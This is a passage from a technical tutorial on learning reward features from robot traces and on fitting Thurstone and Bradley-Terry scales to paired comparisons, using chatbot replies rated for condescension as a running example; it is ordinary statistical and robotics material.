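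When the robot already knew all the properties but one, traces gave more accurate objectives than demonstrations at every amount of data, even though each demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace (61 against 31). The result also held when novices taught the missing property in the simulator and the competing method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

The results were weaker when the robot had to learn everything from scratch. With expert traces, the method did better than inverse reinforcement learning on objectives that combined two or three properties, but inverse reinforcement learning eventually learned the simplest objective, which involved only table height. With novices' traces, the method had no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured the demonstrations and that a mouse is a poor tool for showing movement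 in three dimensions. Both explanations are reasonable, but errors in several properties may also add up when the robot combines them.

Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) partly replicated this work in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*. They used a different arm and collected traces for table height, the laptop and the person on both the real arm and a virtual one seen through a headset. In ten trials with ten traces each, the two sources gave similar errors. The virtual traces did better for the laptop, probably because a translucent column above it showed where to start. The researchers gave all the traces, so the replication shows that the method works with other equipment but adds no evidence about novices.

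### Successors

Moving only the robot leaves some properties ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person keep the robot's motion fixed and move an object instead. None of their models learned from robot traces alone that the laptop was what mattered. When the laptop moved and the cup stayed in place, a model that scores the hand's relation to each object separately learned the property well. They also introduced "no preference" traces, along which every state should have the same value. These can show, for example, that a laptop needs no protection from a closed cup. The researchers again supplied the traces themselves and have yet to study how other people would use the method.

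Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) went back to separate comparisons in *Context Matters*. A person sees two states and picks the one that better respects a single property, or calls them equivalent. If the stove is off, for example, standing close to it is as good as standing far away. The loss again uses the Bradley-Terry model, with a separate weight for "equivalent" answers. In simulations, a robot that had learned properties this way reached the same accuracy as the competing methods with a tenth as many further preference questions. Twelve people also managed to teach their own preferences in person.

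Language may replace some of this work. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to identify a missing property and demonstrations to decide how much it matters. Mehta and Losey (2022) avoid separate properties altogether. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, they train a network to score what the person did above slightly altered versions of the same movement, and report better results than existing methods, especially on unexpected tasks. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 100 papers and concludes that more structured representations match human concepts better but always require more effort from people.

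### Where the spacing comes from

Suppose a trace has three states, whose true values are 1, 0.9 and 0. The person reports that the first has more of the property than the second, and the second more than the third. If nothing limits the scores, the ordering loss has no minimum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.75, doubling them reduces it to 0.27, and further doubling brings it arbitrarily close to zero. Multiplying scores of 10, 9 and 0 by ever larger numbers also brings the loss toward zero, so minimizing the loss does not determine where the middle state belongs between the other two.

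In practice, something always limits the scores, commonly a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. With this penalty, the middle state's score is exactly halfway between the other two, whatever its true value. Reversing the order of the three scores and changing their signs leaves both the loss and the penalty unchanged. Since there is only one best solution, it must also stay the same, so the middle score is zero and the outer scores are equally far from it.

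Fixing the ends at 1 and 0 instead has the same effect. The ordering loss is 1.26 with the middle state at 0.5 and 1.30 with it at its true value of 0.9, so training would move a correct score toward 0.5.

In a longer trace, when differences between scores are small, each later state pushes a state's score up by about the same amount, and each earlier state pushes it down by that amount. The net push depends only on the state's place in the sequence and falls by the same amount at every step, so a strong penalty on squares makes the scores almost evenly spaced. For the five replies, D would score 0.75 instead of its true 0.57.

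Even spacing comes from the penalty. If each of 31 states can take any score from 0 to 1 and there is no other penalty, minimizing the ordering loss puts the first twelve states at 1 and the last twelve at 0, leaving only seven in between.

When a state's score depends on its place in the sequence, the way the software records the movement directly affects the score. The table shows three recordings of one movement, with evenly spaced scores.

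| True values of the recorded states | Score of the state whose true value is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.97, 0.93, 0.9, 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.75 |

The second recording might come from a person who moved slowly at first, and the third from one who slowed down later. Ngui and colleagues' headset system records the arm at short, regular intervals, so lingering in one region adds states there and stretches that part of the scale. A faster recording rate throughout wouldn't change the relative positions much, but it would add many pairs.

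The network weakens this effect because it does not score each state separately. Its inputs are mostly positions, so states close together in space tend to get similar scores. A sharp drop over a short distance requires large weights, which Bobu and colleagues penalize. If the three states are 0, 3 and 30 centimetres from the laptop's centre, a score that falls in a straight line with distance gives the middle one its correct value of 0.9. But if the property stays strong until just before the edge, so that the state with a value of 0.9 is 27 centimetres away, the same straight line gives that state a score of 0.1.

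Most of the properties in the original experiments suited this kind of smoothness because their true values changed in direct proportion to how far the hand moved along a straight path. The small errors are good evidence that traces and a smooth network can learn such properties, but they don't show that the traces determined the spacing. Intrusiveness may not change in proportion to distance, since people might hardly mind a robot at two metres but mind it very much at half a metre.

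Equating the starts and ends of traces adds some information about spacing, because the person decides where to stop. For closeness to a person, the true value reached zero 30 centimetres to the side but 90 centimetres in front. Traces in both directions must cover the full range, so each centimetre to the side has to count three times as much as one in front. Within each trace, the spacing still depends on the recording and the network.

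More recent work on robot learning often explicitly uses elapsed time to space the scores. Its models score a robot's progress in videos of successful tasks. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a model to predict the time between two frames as a fraction of the whole video. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) combines a ranking loss and an end-of-task loss, much like those for traces, with targets that rise evenly over time. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) instead rewards a model only for putting shuffled frames in the right order, so the size of its scores doesn't matter during training.

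Time is a convenient proxy for progress, but models can rely on it too heavily. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that any score that rises with time will agree with the order of the frames in a successful video. They tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases where a robot moved without achieving anything or undid its own work. At each moment, the scores tracked how far the robot had got through its movements more closely than they tracked the state of the task.

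### How much evidence one trace contains

A trace yields far more pairs than the person made judgments. In a trace of 31 states, the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply all 465 pairs, and the person made even those 30 in one continuous movement. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), which trains models on robot recordings, keeps only every sixth frame. Doing the same to this trace would leave six states and 15 pairs, although the person's movement would be the same.

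Errors also come in groups, because a person who misunderstands the property or starts a trace in the wrong place gets hundreds of pairs wrong at once. An analyst who treats the pairs as independent will therefore be far too confident in the result. Randomly sampling whole traces, as Bobu and colleagues did in ten runs for each number of traces, gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with rankings. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) shows that splitting rankings into pairs and treating the pairs as independent can give inconsistent estimates, which need not approach the truth even with unlimited data. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) adds that this problem concerns partial rankings. When each ranking orders all its items, simple splitting works about as well as using the whole ranking.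 A trace orders all its states, but this result offers only limited reassurance because it assumes that rankings vary at random around the true scores, and a person who gives a trace tries to avoid such variation.

Long traces also outweigh short ones, because doubling a trace's length roughly quadruples its number of pairs. A slow teacher's movements therefore count for more than a quick one's. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) divides the weight of each pair by one less than the number of items in its ranking, so doubling a trace's length only doubles its total weight. An analyst who wants every trace to count equally can instead divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs in its trace.

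### Giving good traces

The experiments and the calculations above suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose a property that can fall steadily along a path. For directness, that means the amount of directness, not how suitable it is.
2. Start where the property is strongest and stop where it disappears. If that isn't possible, label the start or end with a percentage.
3. Vary whatever shouldn't matter. For the laptop, Bobu and colleagues moved away in several directions and from several heights, and when the laptop's location was going to change, they gave traces with it in different places.
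4. Move at an even pace and remove pauses. Even pacing prevents accidental stretching, but it doesn't make the spacing correct.
5. Add traces along which the property should stay the same.
6. Keep some whole traces out of training and check whether the network orders their states correctly. Then give one trace again at a different speed. If the scores of the same states shift noticeably after retraining, their spacing came partly from the clock.

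Correct order and correct spacing need separate checks. Ngui and colleagues (2026) did this by reporting a rank correlation, which depends only on order, alongside the squared error. No formula gives the true values for condescension, so the analyst would need separate judgments about distances.

Regions that the traces miss are hard to notice because the network gives every state a score, even one far from any trace. Bobu and colleagues suggest training several networks on the same traces and asking for new traces where the networks disagree. A picture of the learned scores also helps. Their volunteers saw one after the practice round, along with an explanation of what had gone wrong.

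A network trained on correlated inputs does well on familiar cases and poorly once the situation changes. When Bobu and colleagues gave the network positions as well as the hand's orientation, errors rose sharply for the moved laptop and for closeness to a person. An automatic test for choosing one kind of input was right about 85% of the time, but made learning worse when it was wrong. Texts have the same problem. If someone makes a reply less condescending by repeatedly cutting sentences, the network may learn to measure length, so the person should also write long respectful replies and short rude ones.

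Reversals happen when the person overshoots or backtracks. If the last ten states of a 31-state trace run in the wrong direction, all 45 pairs among them are in the wrong order. The person can discard such a trace or cut it before the reversal. When the recording shows a robot trying and failing, the setback may be informative, and *Beyond Monotonic Progress* assigns these moments lower value than those before and after. The order of frames is then a poor test of the model. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) notes that a common measure of agreement with that order can penalize a model for correctly lowering its score during a mistake.

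Some concepts don't suit traces. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which may be so abstract that a person can recognize it without knowing how to move the arm to show it. Rules with a sharp boundary are also hard to teach this way. If a robot must never cross a line on the floor, every state on the permitted side is equally acceptable, so those states have no order for a trace to show, and a smooth network will blur the jump at the line. Separate comparisons that allow "equivalent" as an answer are a better way to teach such a rule.

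## Fitting a scale with Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

Choice rates can show how far apart replies are on a scale, which a feature trace does not. Suppose raters pick C over B as the more condescending reply in 69% of comparisons, and D over C in 84%. To turn these rates into distances, an analyst needs a theory of why raters disagree.

### Thurstone's law

Thurstone supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a rater looks at it. Reply C might seem harmless at one moment and slightly condescending at the next. The item's scale value is its average impression, and its spread, which Thurstone called "discriminal dispersion", is the standard deviation of its impressions. A rater who compares two items picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment.

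Let the impressions of *x* and *y* vary normally around *c*(*x*) and *c*(*y*), with spreads σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation *r*. The difference between the two impressions is then also normal. Its mean is *c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*), and its standard deviation is

*s* = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂).

The rater picks *x* whenever this difference is above zero, which has the probability

*P*(*x*, *y*) = Φ((*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*)) / *s*),

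where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Solving for the distance gives the law of comparative judgment:

*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*) = *z* × *s*.

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed rate, such as 0 for 50% and 1 for 84%.

For a single rater, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing on which impressions vary normally, so he did not count normality as an assumption. The definition can still be tested, because one spacing has to make the impressions of every item normal. For a group of raters who each judge a pair once, normality is an assumption, which Thurstone thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way". Such a split is easy to imagine with condescension, since Reply D congratulates the user on trying, which some people may find kind and others patronising.

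The full law has too many unknowns to solve. If every pair has its own correlation, each new pair adds an unknown as well as an equation, so there are never enough equations. With one correlation for all pairs, *n* items leave 2*n* − 1 unknowns, so at least five items are needed, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with different simplifications. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case V also assumes all the spreads are equal, so *s* is the same for every pair and can serve as the unit. The distance between two items is then *z*.

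Raters pick C over B in 69% of comparisons, which puts C 0.50 above B. They pick D over C in 84%, which puts D 0.99 above C. D is therefore 1.49 above B, so raters should pick D over B in about 93% of comparisons. Apart from rounding, these distances match the gaps between the assumed values of 0.5, 1 and 2.

### Unequal spreads and shared noise

Case V also allows a rater's impressions of two replies to be correlated. A rater in an uncharitable mood may find both replies more condescending than usual, but the shift cancels out when the rater compares them. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that a correlation that is the same for all pairs changes only the scale's unit, so it can't be estimated from the choices.

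Unequal spreads distort the scale more. As the items with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units showed, gaps of different sizes can be equally noticeable if the spread grows along the scale. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) gives an example with three specimens of handwriting. The gap between the first two is 1 unit, the gap between the last two is 1.5 units, and each spread is 1.5 times the one before. Judges notice each difference 71% of the time, so Case V would treat the two gaps as equal.

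The error is hard to detect by comparing the first specimen with the third. Case V predicts that judges will prefer the third 86.6% of the time, and the true rate is 84.5%, so an analyst would need more than a thousand comparisons of that pair to notice the difference. Unequal spreads are easier to spot in another of Thurstone's examples, where two specimens tie with each other, but one beats a third specimen 90 or 95% of the time and the other only 70 or 80%. Equal spreads cannot produce this pattern. Thurstone's later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gave a way to estimate the spreads and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

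### Bradley-Terry and the multiplication of odds

The Bradley-Terry model can start from a rule about choices, without any theory of impressions. The rule, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by Good, is that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A rate of 69% means odds of 2.23 to 1, and 84% means odds of 5.25 to 1. The odds of D over B are then 2.23 × 5.25, or 11.7 to 1, which is a rate of 92%.

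To derive the logistic curve, let *c*(*x*) be the logarithm of the odds that raters pick *x* over a reference item, say A. By the rule, the odds of *x* over *y* are the odds of *x* over A times the odds of A over *y*, which is e^*c*(*x*) / e^*c*(*y*). As a probability, this is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = *c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*). The ordering loss for traces is based on this formula.

Hamilton and colleagues describe Jech's argument for multiplying odds when two items, *x* and *z*, never meet but each has been compared with a third item, *y*. Jech counts a win for *x* over *z* when *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, counts a win for *z* when both results go the other way, and ignores mixed results. Among the counted results, the odds of *x* over *z* are the odds of *x* over *y* multiplied by the odds of *y* over *z*. Jech thought this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete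 tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". It is a sensible convention for items that never meet, but when raters compare *x* and *z* directly, their judgments need not follow it.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be derived from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two items to stay the same whatever other items are on offer. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) separates this axiom from the weaker condition that the rates of choosing *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* always determine the rate of choosing *x* over *z* through some continuous rule. If the weaker condition holds and the set of items is rich enough to produce every possible rate, then a single scale with some S-shaped curve describes all the choices. Adding Luce's axiom makes the curve logistic.

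### How much the curve matters

Yellott's paper shows that Thurstone's model makes the same predictions as Bradley-Terry if the noise in its independent impressions follows the double exponential distribution instead of the normal. The double exponential is skewed to one side and has the cumulative form exp(−e^(−*t*)). The predictions match because the difference between two such impressions follows the logistic curve. Normal noise never gives an exact match. Some other distributions do for pairs, but only the double exponential works if raters also choose from sets of three.

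It is very close, however. The table applies three curves to the same two rates. The third, the Laplace curve, gives the same predictions for pairs as a threshold model of choice that Dawkins proposed in 1969. Each curve has its own unit, so only the ratios can be compared between curves.

| Curve | Gap from B to C | Gap from C to D | Ratio of the gaps | Predicted rate for D over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
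| Normal (Thurstone, Case V) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 93% |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 0.80 | 1.66 | 2.1 | 92% |
| Laplace (Dawkins) | 0.48 | 1.14 | 2.4 | 90% |

An analyst who knew the first two rates exactly would still need about 2,500 comparisons of B and D to tell the normal prediction from the logistic one. Thurstone hoped experimenters would find out which distribution left the smallest discrepancies, and said this might be the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. With ordinary amounts of data, the discrepancies are too small to show which distribution fits better. Hamilton and colleagues report that the normal and logistic models usually give very similar fits.

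The predicted rates differ by only three points between the curves, but the ratio of the second gap to the first differs more, at 2 on the normal curve and 2.4 on the Laplace curve. The choice of curve therefore matters little for ranking replies or predicting choices, but it matters somewhat for weighing condescension against helpfulness.

The curves also differ for pairs that are far apart. If both models put one unit of the assumed scale at 84%, we would expect raters to wrongly pick A over E about once in 4,300 comparisons on the normal curve and once in 330 on the logistic one. One careless click on such a pair therefore distorts a Thurstone fit more than a Bradley-Terry fit.

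### When the rates do not add up

Suppose raters pick D over B in only 80% of comparisons, instead of the 90 to 93% that the three curves predict. No increasing curve can fit this result. D is above C and C is above B, so the distance from B to D is larger than the distance from C to D, and any increasing curve must give it a rate above 84%. A result of 88% would contradict these three curves but not every increasing curve.

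In a small study, chance could explain why the three distances don't add up. With 20 comparisons of each pair, the shortfall is about 1.2 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error), which is unremarkable. With 100 comparisons, it is 2.6 standard errors.

If chance is not the cause, raters may be using more than one property, or different raters may have judged different pairs. Shared wording could also be the cause, as with replies A and B. If C and D are nearly the same text, a rater's impressions of them will tend to vary together. If all spreads are equal and only the impressions of C and D are correlated, at 0.88, then the values 0, 0.50 and 0.84 for B, C and D reproduce all three rates. These values put D closer to C than C is to B, the reverse of the assumed spacing. The 80% therefore rules out a single scale only if the noise is the same for every pair.

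Pair comparisons can't show whether this explanation is right. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that when correlations can vary freely, infinitely many combinations of scale values and correlations give exactly the same pair probabilities. In the simplest case, all the scale values are equal and every pair probability is 50% whatever the correlations are. Asking people to pick the best of three items identifies both the scale values and the correlations, once the scale's zero and unit are fixed by convention. For condescension, the analyst would ask raters to pick the most condescending of three replies.

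### Maximum likelihood

With many pairs, the observed distances never add up exactly, so the analyst looks for the scale values that make the observed choices most probable. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the number of times raters picked *x* over *y*, and let *F* be the chosen curve. The values to find are those that maximize the log-likelihood

ℓ(*c*) = Σ *w*(*x*, *y*) log *F*(*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*)).

For both the normal and the logistic curve, this function has no local maximum lower than its global maximum, so a computer can start searching for the maximum from any point. The choices don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so the analyst sets one item's value to zero or makes the values sum to zero.

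Under Bradley-Terry, the solution has a simple property. Each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually had. Zermelo's algorithm from the 1920s uses this property. It works with strengths *γ*(*x*) = e^*c*(*x*) and repeatedly replaces each strength with

wins of *x* / Σ [*n*(*x*, *y*) / (*γ*(*x*) + *γ*(*y*))],

where *n*(*x*, *y*) is the number of comparisons between *x* and *y*, and the sum runs over all opponents of *x*.

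For example, in 100 comparisons of each pair among B, C and D, C beats B 69 times, D beats C 84 times and D beats B 92 times. B has 39 wins in total, C has 85 and D has 176. If all the strengths start at 1, the first round changes them to 0.39, 0.85 and 1.76, and the second to 0.31, 0.71 and 2.07. They converge to the proportions 1 to 2.2 to 11.6. Taking logarithms and setting B to zero gives scale values of 0, 0.80 and 2.45.

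*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a rearrangement by Newman that usually converges much faster, though it can fail if the software updates all the items at once and most comparisons are between two separate groups. Ordinary logistic regression software also works, with one row for each comparison, a 1 in the first item's column and a −1 in the second's.

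### When no finite scale exists

Sometimes the likelihood has no single highest point. Ford showed in 1957 that it has one exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, raters have picked some item in each group over some item in the other.

The comparison graph can fail this condition by splitting into disconnected groups. If raters compared A only with B, and compared C, D and E only with one another, adding 10 to the values of C, D and E would not change the predicted rate for any pair they compared. The data therefore can't show whether E is more condescending than A.

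A different failure occurs when an item never loses. If raters pick E in every comparison it appears in, raising its value always improves the likelihood, so the estimate grows without limit. If the assumed values and Case V are correct, there is about a 10% chance of this happening when each pair is compared 30 times. Similarly, if C, D and E win every comparison against A and B, the estimated gap between the two groups grows without limit, even if raters disagree about the order within each group. A feature trace always fails Ford's condition because all its comparisons run in one direction.

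The usual remedy is a penalty on large values or a prior distribution, which always gives a finite estimate. Some priors amount to adding a few fictitious comparisons. Suppose E beats D 100 times out of 100. Adding half a fictitious win for each side gives a gap of 5.3 units of log-odds, while adding a tenth of a win for each gives 6.9. Because the estimate depends so much on the analyst's choice of prior, it would be more honest to report a lower limit. These 100 comparisons alone show with 95% confidence that E beats D at least 97% of the time, so the gap is at least 3.5. Adding a reply that falls between D and E would be better still.

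### Which pairs to compare, and how many

Thurstone pointed out that judges' choices give a more reliable estimate of the distance between two items when they rank one above the other 55% of the time than when they do so 99% of the time. By his weighting, a judgment of the 99% pair carries about a ninth as much information as a judgment of the 55% pair, so close pairs give the most information per judgment.

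Suppose an analyst can collect 400 comparisons to estimate the distance between replies A and E. In the four neighbouring pairs from A to E, raters pick the reply closer to E 69, 69, 84 and 93% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, the estimated total distance is 5.85 units of log-odds, with a standard error of 0.57. If all 400 comparisons were between A and E directly, the standard error would be about 0.93 at best, and there would be a roughly one-in-three chance that raters would pick E in all 400, leaving no finite estimate.

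A chain of only adjacent pairs, though, contains no triangles, so its rates can't be checked against each other. The four distances fit any four rates perfectly, and an odd rate for one pair shifts every item beyond it. Adding the pairs two steps apart (A and C, B and D, C and E) gives three triangles to check, and judges are nearly unanimous only on C and E.

With many items, the analyst can choose pairs at random. Fang and colleagues review theorems showing that the largest error among the estimates still shrinks as items are added, as long as the share of pairs compared is at least on the order of (log *n*)/*n*. For 50 replies, this is about 8%, or some 96 of the 1,225 pairs. The theorems leave out a constant, so a careful analyst would compare several times as many. The standard theory also requires that the choice of pairs not depend on the results, so the analyst should use a separate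 pilot to identify close replies.

Pukdee and colleagues tested how the comparison plan affects rankings in simulations with 16 items. For a plain list of items, their connectivity measure reflects how hard it is to cut the comparison graph into two parts. Plans that drew the losing items mostly from the extremes of the scale had low connectivity and ranked items poorly. High connectivity did not guarantee good rankings, because items with very similar scores remained hard to order.

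The number of comparisons needed per pair depends on what the scale is for. Under Bradley-Terry, the distance estimated from *n* comparisons of a pair with rate *p* has a standard error of 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). With 100 comparisons per pair, the gap from B to C is 0.80 ± 0.42 and the gap from C to D is 1.66 ± 0.53, at 95% confidence. This is enough to establish the order, but the second gap could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the first. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, that range narrows to between 1.7 and 2.5. A designer who only wants a ranking therefore needs far fewer comparisons than one who wants to trade condescension against another concept.

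Intervals for differences are more useful than intervals for single values, because the zero is a convention. If the analyst sets A to zero, A appears to have no error and the uncertainty about it moves into every other value. Simulation is a simple way to obtain the intervals. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* uses simulated experiments to put error bars on Case V scales. Many researchers had found this so difficult that some gave up Thurstone's method. Refitting the model to resampled data also works. When each rater has judged many pairs, the analyst should resample whole raters, because one person's judgments are not independent of each other.

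### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

A computer will return scale values and standard errors for B, C and D even if the rate for D over B is 80%. With 100 comparisons of each pair, raters produced rates of 69, 84 and 80%. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 63, 78 and 86%, so it is off by six points on every pair.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, such a fit converges to the Bradley-Terry scale with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true rates and the model's. For each pair, this divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with the wrong probability. The average over pairs weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the model is true, the weights don't matter in the long run, because one scale matches the true rate for every pair that raters compared. Otherwise, no scale matches them all, and the fit tends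 to be closest for the pairs that raters compared most.

The next table keeps the rates at 69, 84 and 80% and changes only the number of comparisons.

| Sampling plan | Gap from B to C | Gap from C to D | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for all pairs | 0.54 | 1.27 | 2.4 |
| Ten times as many for B and C | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.5 |
| Ten times as many for C and D | 0.43 | 1.60 | 3.7 |
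| Ten times as many for B and D | 0.38 | 1.07 | 2.8 |

The raters' opinions are identical in all four rows, but the ratio of the gaps ranges from 1.5 to 3.7. Collecting more data under the same plan would only make the analyst more confident in the number that plan produces.

In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues compared choices that followed the Bradley-Terry model with choices that violated it but whose closest Bradley-Terry fit had the same scores. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to the target in both cases, so stable scores are not evidence that the model holds. But the predicted choice rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the model was wrong, compared with 2.8 when it was right.

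They also suggest that pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other, such as replies A and B, are a warning sign. An analyst who builds many such pairs for convenience gives them a large weight in the fit.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) uses a likelihood that gives every compared pair the same weight, however often raters judged it. Accidental differences in the number of comparisons therefore don't affect the weights, although pairs that nobody compared still have none. One could instead weight each pair by how often the chatbot will have to choose between replies like those in the pair. Neither weighting corrects a wrong model, but both let the researcher decide which pairs the fitted scale should match most closely.

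### More flexible models

If the assumed curve is wrong, the analyst can estimate one from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) first fits the scale values using the logistic curve. It then holds those values fixed, fits the best curve that never falls, and repeats the two steps with the new curve. The fit to the training data cannot get worse between rounds. In tests on simulated data and on football, baseball and tennis results, the method could improve both predictions and rankings.

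This flexibility has drawbacks. After the first round the likelihood may have local maxima, so the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best. The fitted curve often has flat stretches, where items with different scale values get a predicted rate of exactly 50%. Yamasaki presents this as an advantage when the data are too sparse to order two items, but recommends ranking items by their average predicted rate against all the others, since the scale values no longer rank them well. The curve can also predict a rate of exactly zero, which makes the usual log-likelihood score on new data unusable.

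A more basic difficulty for measuring a concept is that, when the curve is unknown, a few items are compatible with a range of spacings. The procedure returns only one, which may depend on the logistic curve it started from. It is a good tool for predicting choices, but its spacings are doubtful evidence of whether the step from C to D is twice the step from B to C.

A still looser model orders the items without placing them on a scale. It requires that a higher item never does worse than a lower one against the same opponent. Given the right order, it fits the training data at least as well as Yamasaki's model, but it doesn't measure distances between items. Fang and colleagues also mention methods that estimate the whole table of rates under other restrictions. Five replies have ten pair rates, which Bradley-Terry describes with four free numbers. A looser model can match more of those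 ten rates but gives less information about amounts of condescension.

None of these curve-fitting methods can account for an 80% rate for D over B. Doing so would require a model with pair-specific noise, a second property, or separate scales for different raters.

### Checking the fit

The analyst can check additivity first, before fitting a model. For every triangle of compared items, the analyst converts the three rates to *z* values or log-odds and checks whether the two shorter distances add up to the longest one, within sampling error. In a large set, some triangles will fail by chance, so Makur and Singh's test, which works for any given curve, is useful for checking the whole set. It measures how far the observed rates are from the nearest set of rates that the model allows. When raters compare every pair, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion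 to 1/√(*nk*), where *n* is the number of items and *k* the number of comparisons per pair. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons per pair. The test can't show whether the model fits pairs that nobody compared.

The analyst should then hold out whole pairs, fit the model to the rest and predict the rates for the held-out pairs. Holding out single judgments is a weaker check, because other judgments of the same pair stay in the data. The remaining pairs must still meet Ford's condition. In the example, a model fitted without the comparisons of B and D would predict 92% for that pair, and comparing this with the observed 80% would reveal the model's error.

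These predictions need a fair baseline. In the documentation for a Thurstone scaling program, Revelle warns that the program's fit index was almost perfect for 100 random orderings. The index divides the squared errors by the squared rates, and random orderings produce rates near 50%, which a scale with nearly equal values predicts well. A better baseline is a model that predicts 50% for every pair. If the fitted scale can't beat this baseline on held-out pairs, the raters have not shown that they can tell the items apart.

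The analyst then refits the data with at least one other curve. Usually the curves' predictions will be too similar to choose between them. The report should then give the ratios of the gaps for each curve, since the difference between the ratios comes from the method.

The last check, and the most direct test of the spacing, is to refit the model on subsets of pairs. The analyst can fit the close and distant pairs separately, or leave out one group of comparisons at a time, as long as the graph stays connected. If one curve fits all pairs, the refits will agree within sampling error. Ordinary standard errors can't reveal a disagreement between refits, because they are calculated as if the model were correct. If the ratio of two gaps shifts as much as it does in the table of sampling plans, the analyst should report the order of the replies and the range of ratios instead of a single ratio.

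## Collecting evidence about distances

A designer who weighs condescension against helpfulness needs to know the relative sizes of the gaps between replies. To estimate these from binary comparisons, the designer must assume a curve that relates the size of a gap to how often raters choose one reply over the other. The designer can also ask raters how large a difference is, time their answers, or ask them which of two differences is larger. Each option has drawbacks and adds its own assumption.

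### Graded comparisons

The easiest addition is to let raters answer "slightly more" or "much more". They have already read both replies, so the extra detail takes little time.

Thurstone's model needs only one more step to cover these answers. A rater says "much more" when the impression of the difference between two replies is above a threshold *τ*, not just above zero. If *d* is the difference between their scale values and *F* is the link function, then

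*P*(more at all) = *F*(*d*) and *P*(much more) = *F*(*d* − *τ*).

The probability of "slightly more" is the difference between the two. Each further category adds another threshold.

Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds for "much more" and "much less" are 1 and −1. The values assumed for the chatbot replies then give these rates.

| Comparison | Gap | Much more | Slightly more | Slightly less | Much less |
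|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.5 | 31% | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| E against D | 1.5 | 69% | 24% | 6% | 1% |

The threshold for "much more" provides a common unit for comparing gaps. Raters call B more condescending than A 69% of the time, and much more condescending 31% of the time. On a symmetric curve, these rates correspond to points equally far from zero on opposite sides, so the threshold must be twice the gap from A to B. Raters also call E much more condescending than D 69% of the time, so the gap from D to E exceeds the threshold by exactly the gap from A to B. The gap from D to E is therefore three times the gap from A to B, whatever the curve's shape beyond its symmetry. Binary answers would give only the rates at which raters call B more condescending than A (69%) and E more condescending than D (93%). The ratio would then depend on the assumed curve, and would be 3.0 on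 the normal, 3.3 on the logistic and 4.2 on the Laplace.

Real rates rarely match this neatly, so the analyst still needs a curve to interpolate between them. But the curve is now easier to test, because if the normal curve is right, the *z* values for "more at all" and "much more" must differ by the same amount for every pair.

Graded answers help most with large gaps, where nearly everyone picks the same reply and only the strength of the answer varies. If the thresholds are known, one graded answer carries as much information as 1.5 binary answers for a gap of 0.5, 2.4 for a gap of 1.5, and 5.5 for the gap of 2.5 between C and E. Using graded answers requires assuming that "much more" marks the same amount for every pair, and for every rater unless the model gives raters their own thresholds.

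### Learning the thresholds

Developers of reward models have often assigned their own numbers to graded answers, without a model of how raters choose the answers. For Llama 2, Meta's developers tried increasing the required score difference by 3, 2, 1 or 0, with larger increases for stronger preferences. Others multiplied the loss by the strength of the answer or converted answers into probabilities such as 95% and 85%.

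Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the thresholds together with the scores, using the logistic curve. They prove that the thresholds must be symmetric around zero if swapping the two responses reverses the answer, which halves the number of thresholds to learn. They also prove that, as with feature traces, the loss has no minimum when the scores and thresholds fit every training answer, so they add a penalty on the thresholds.

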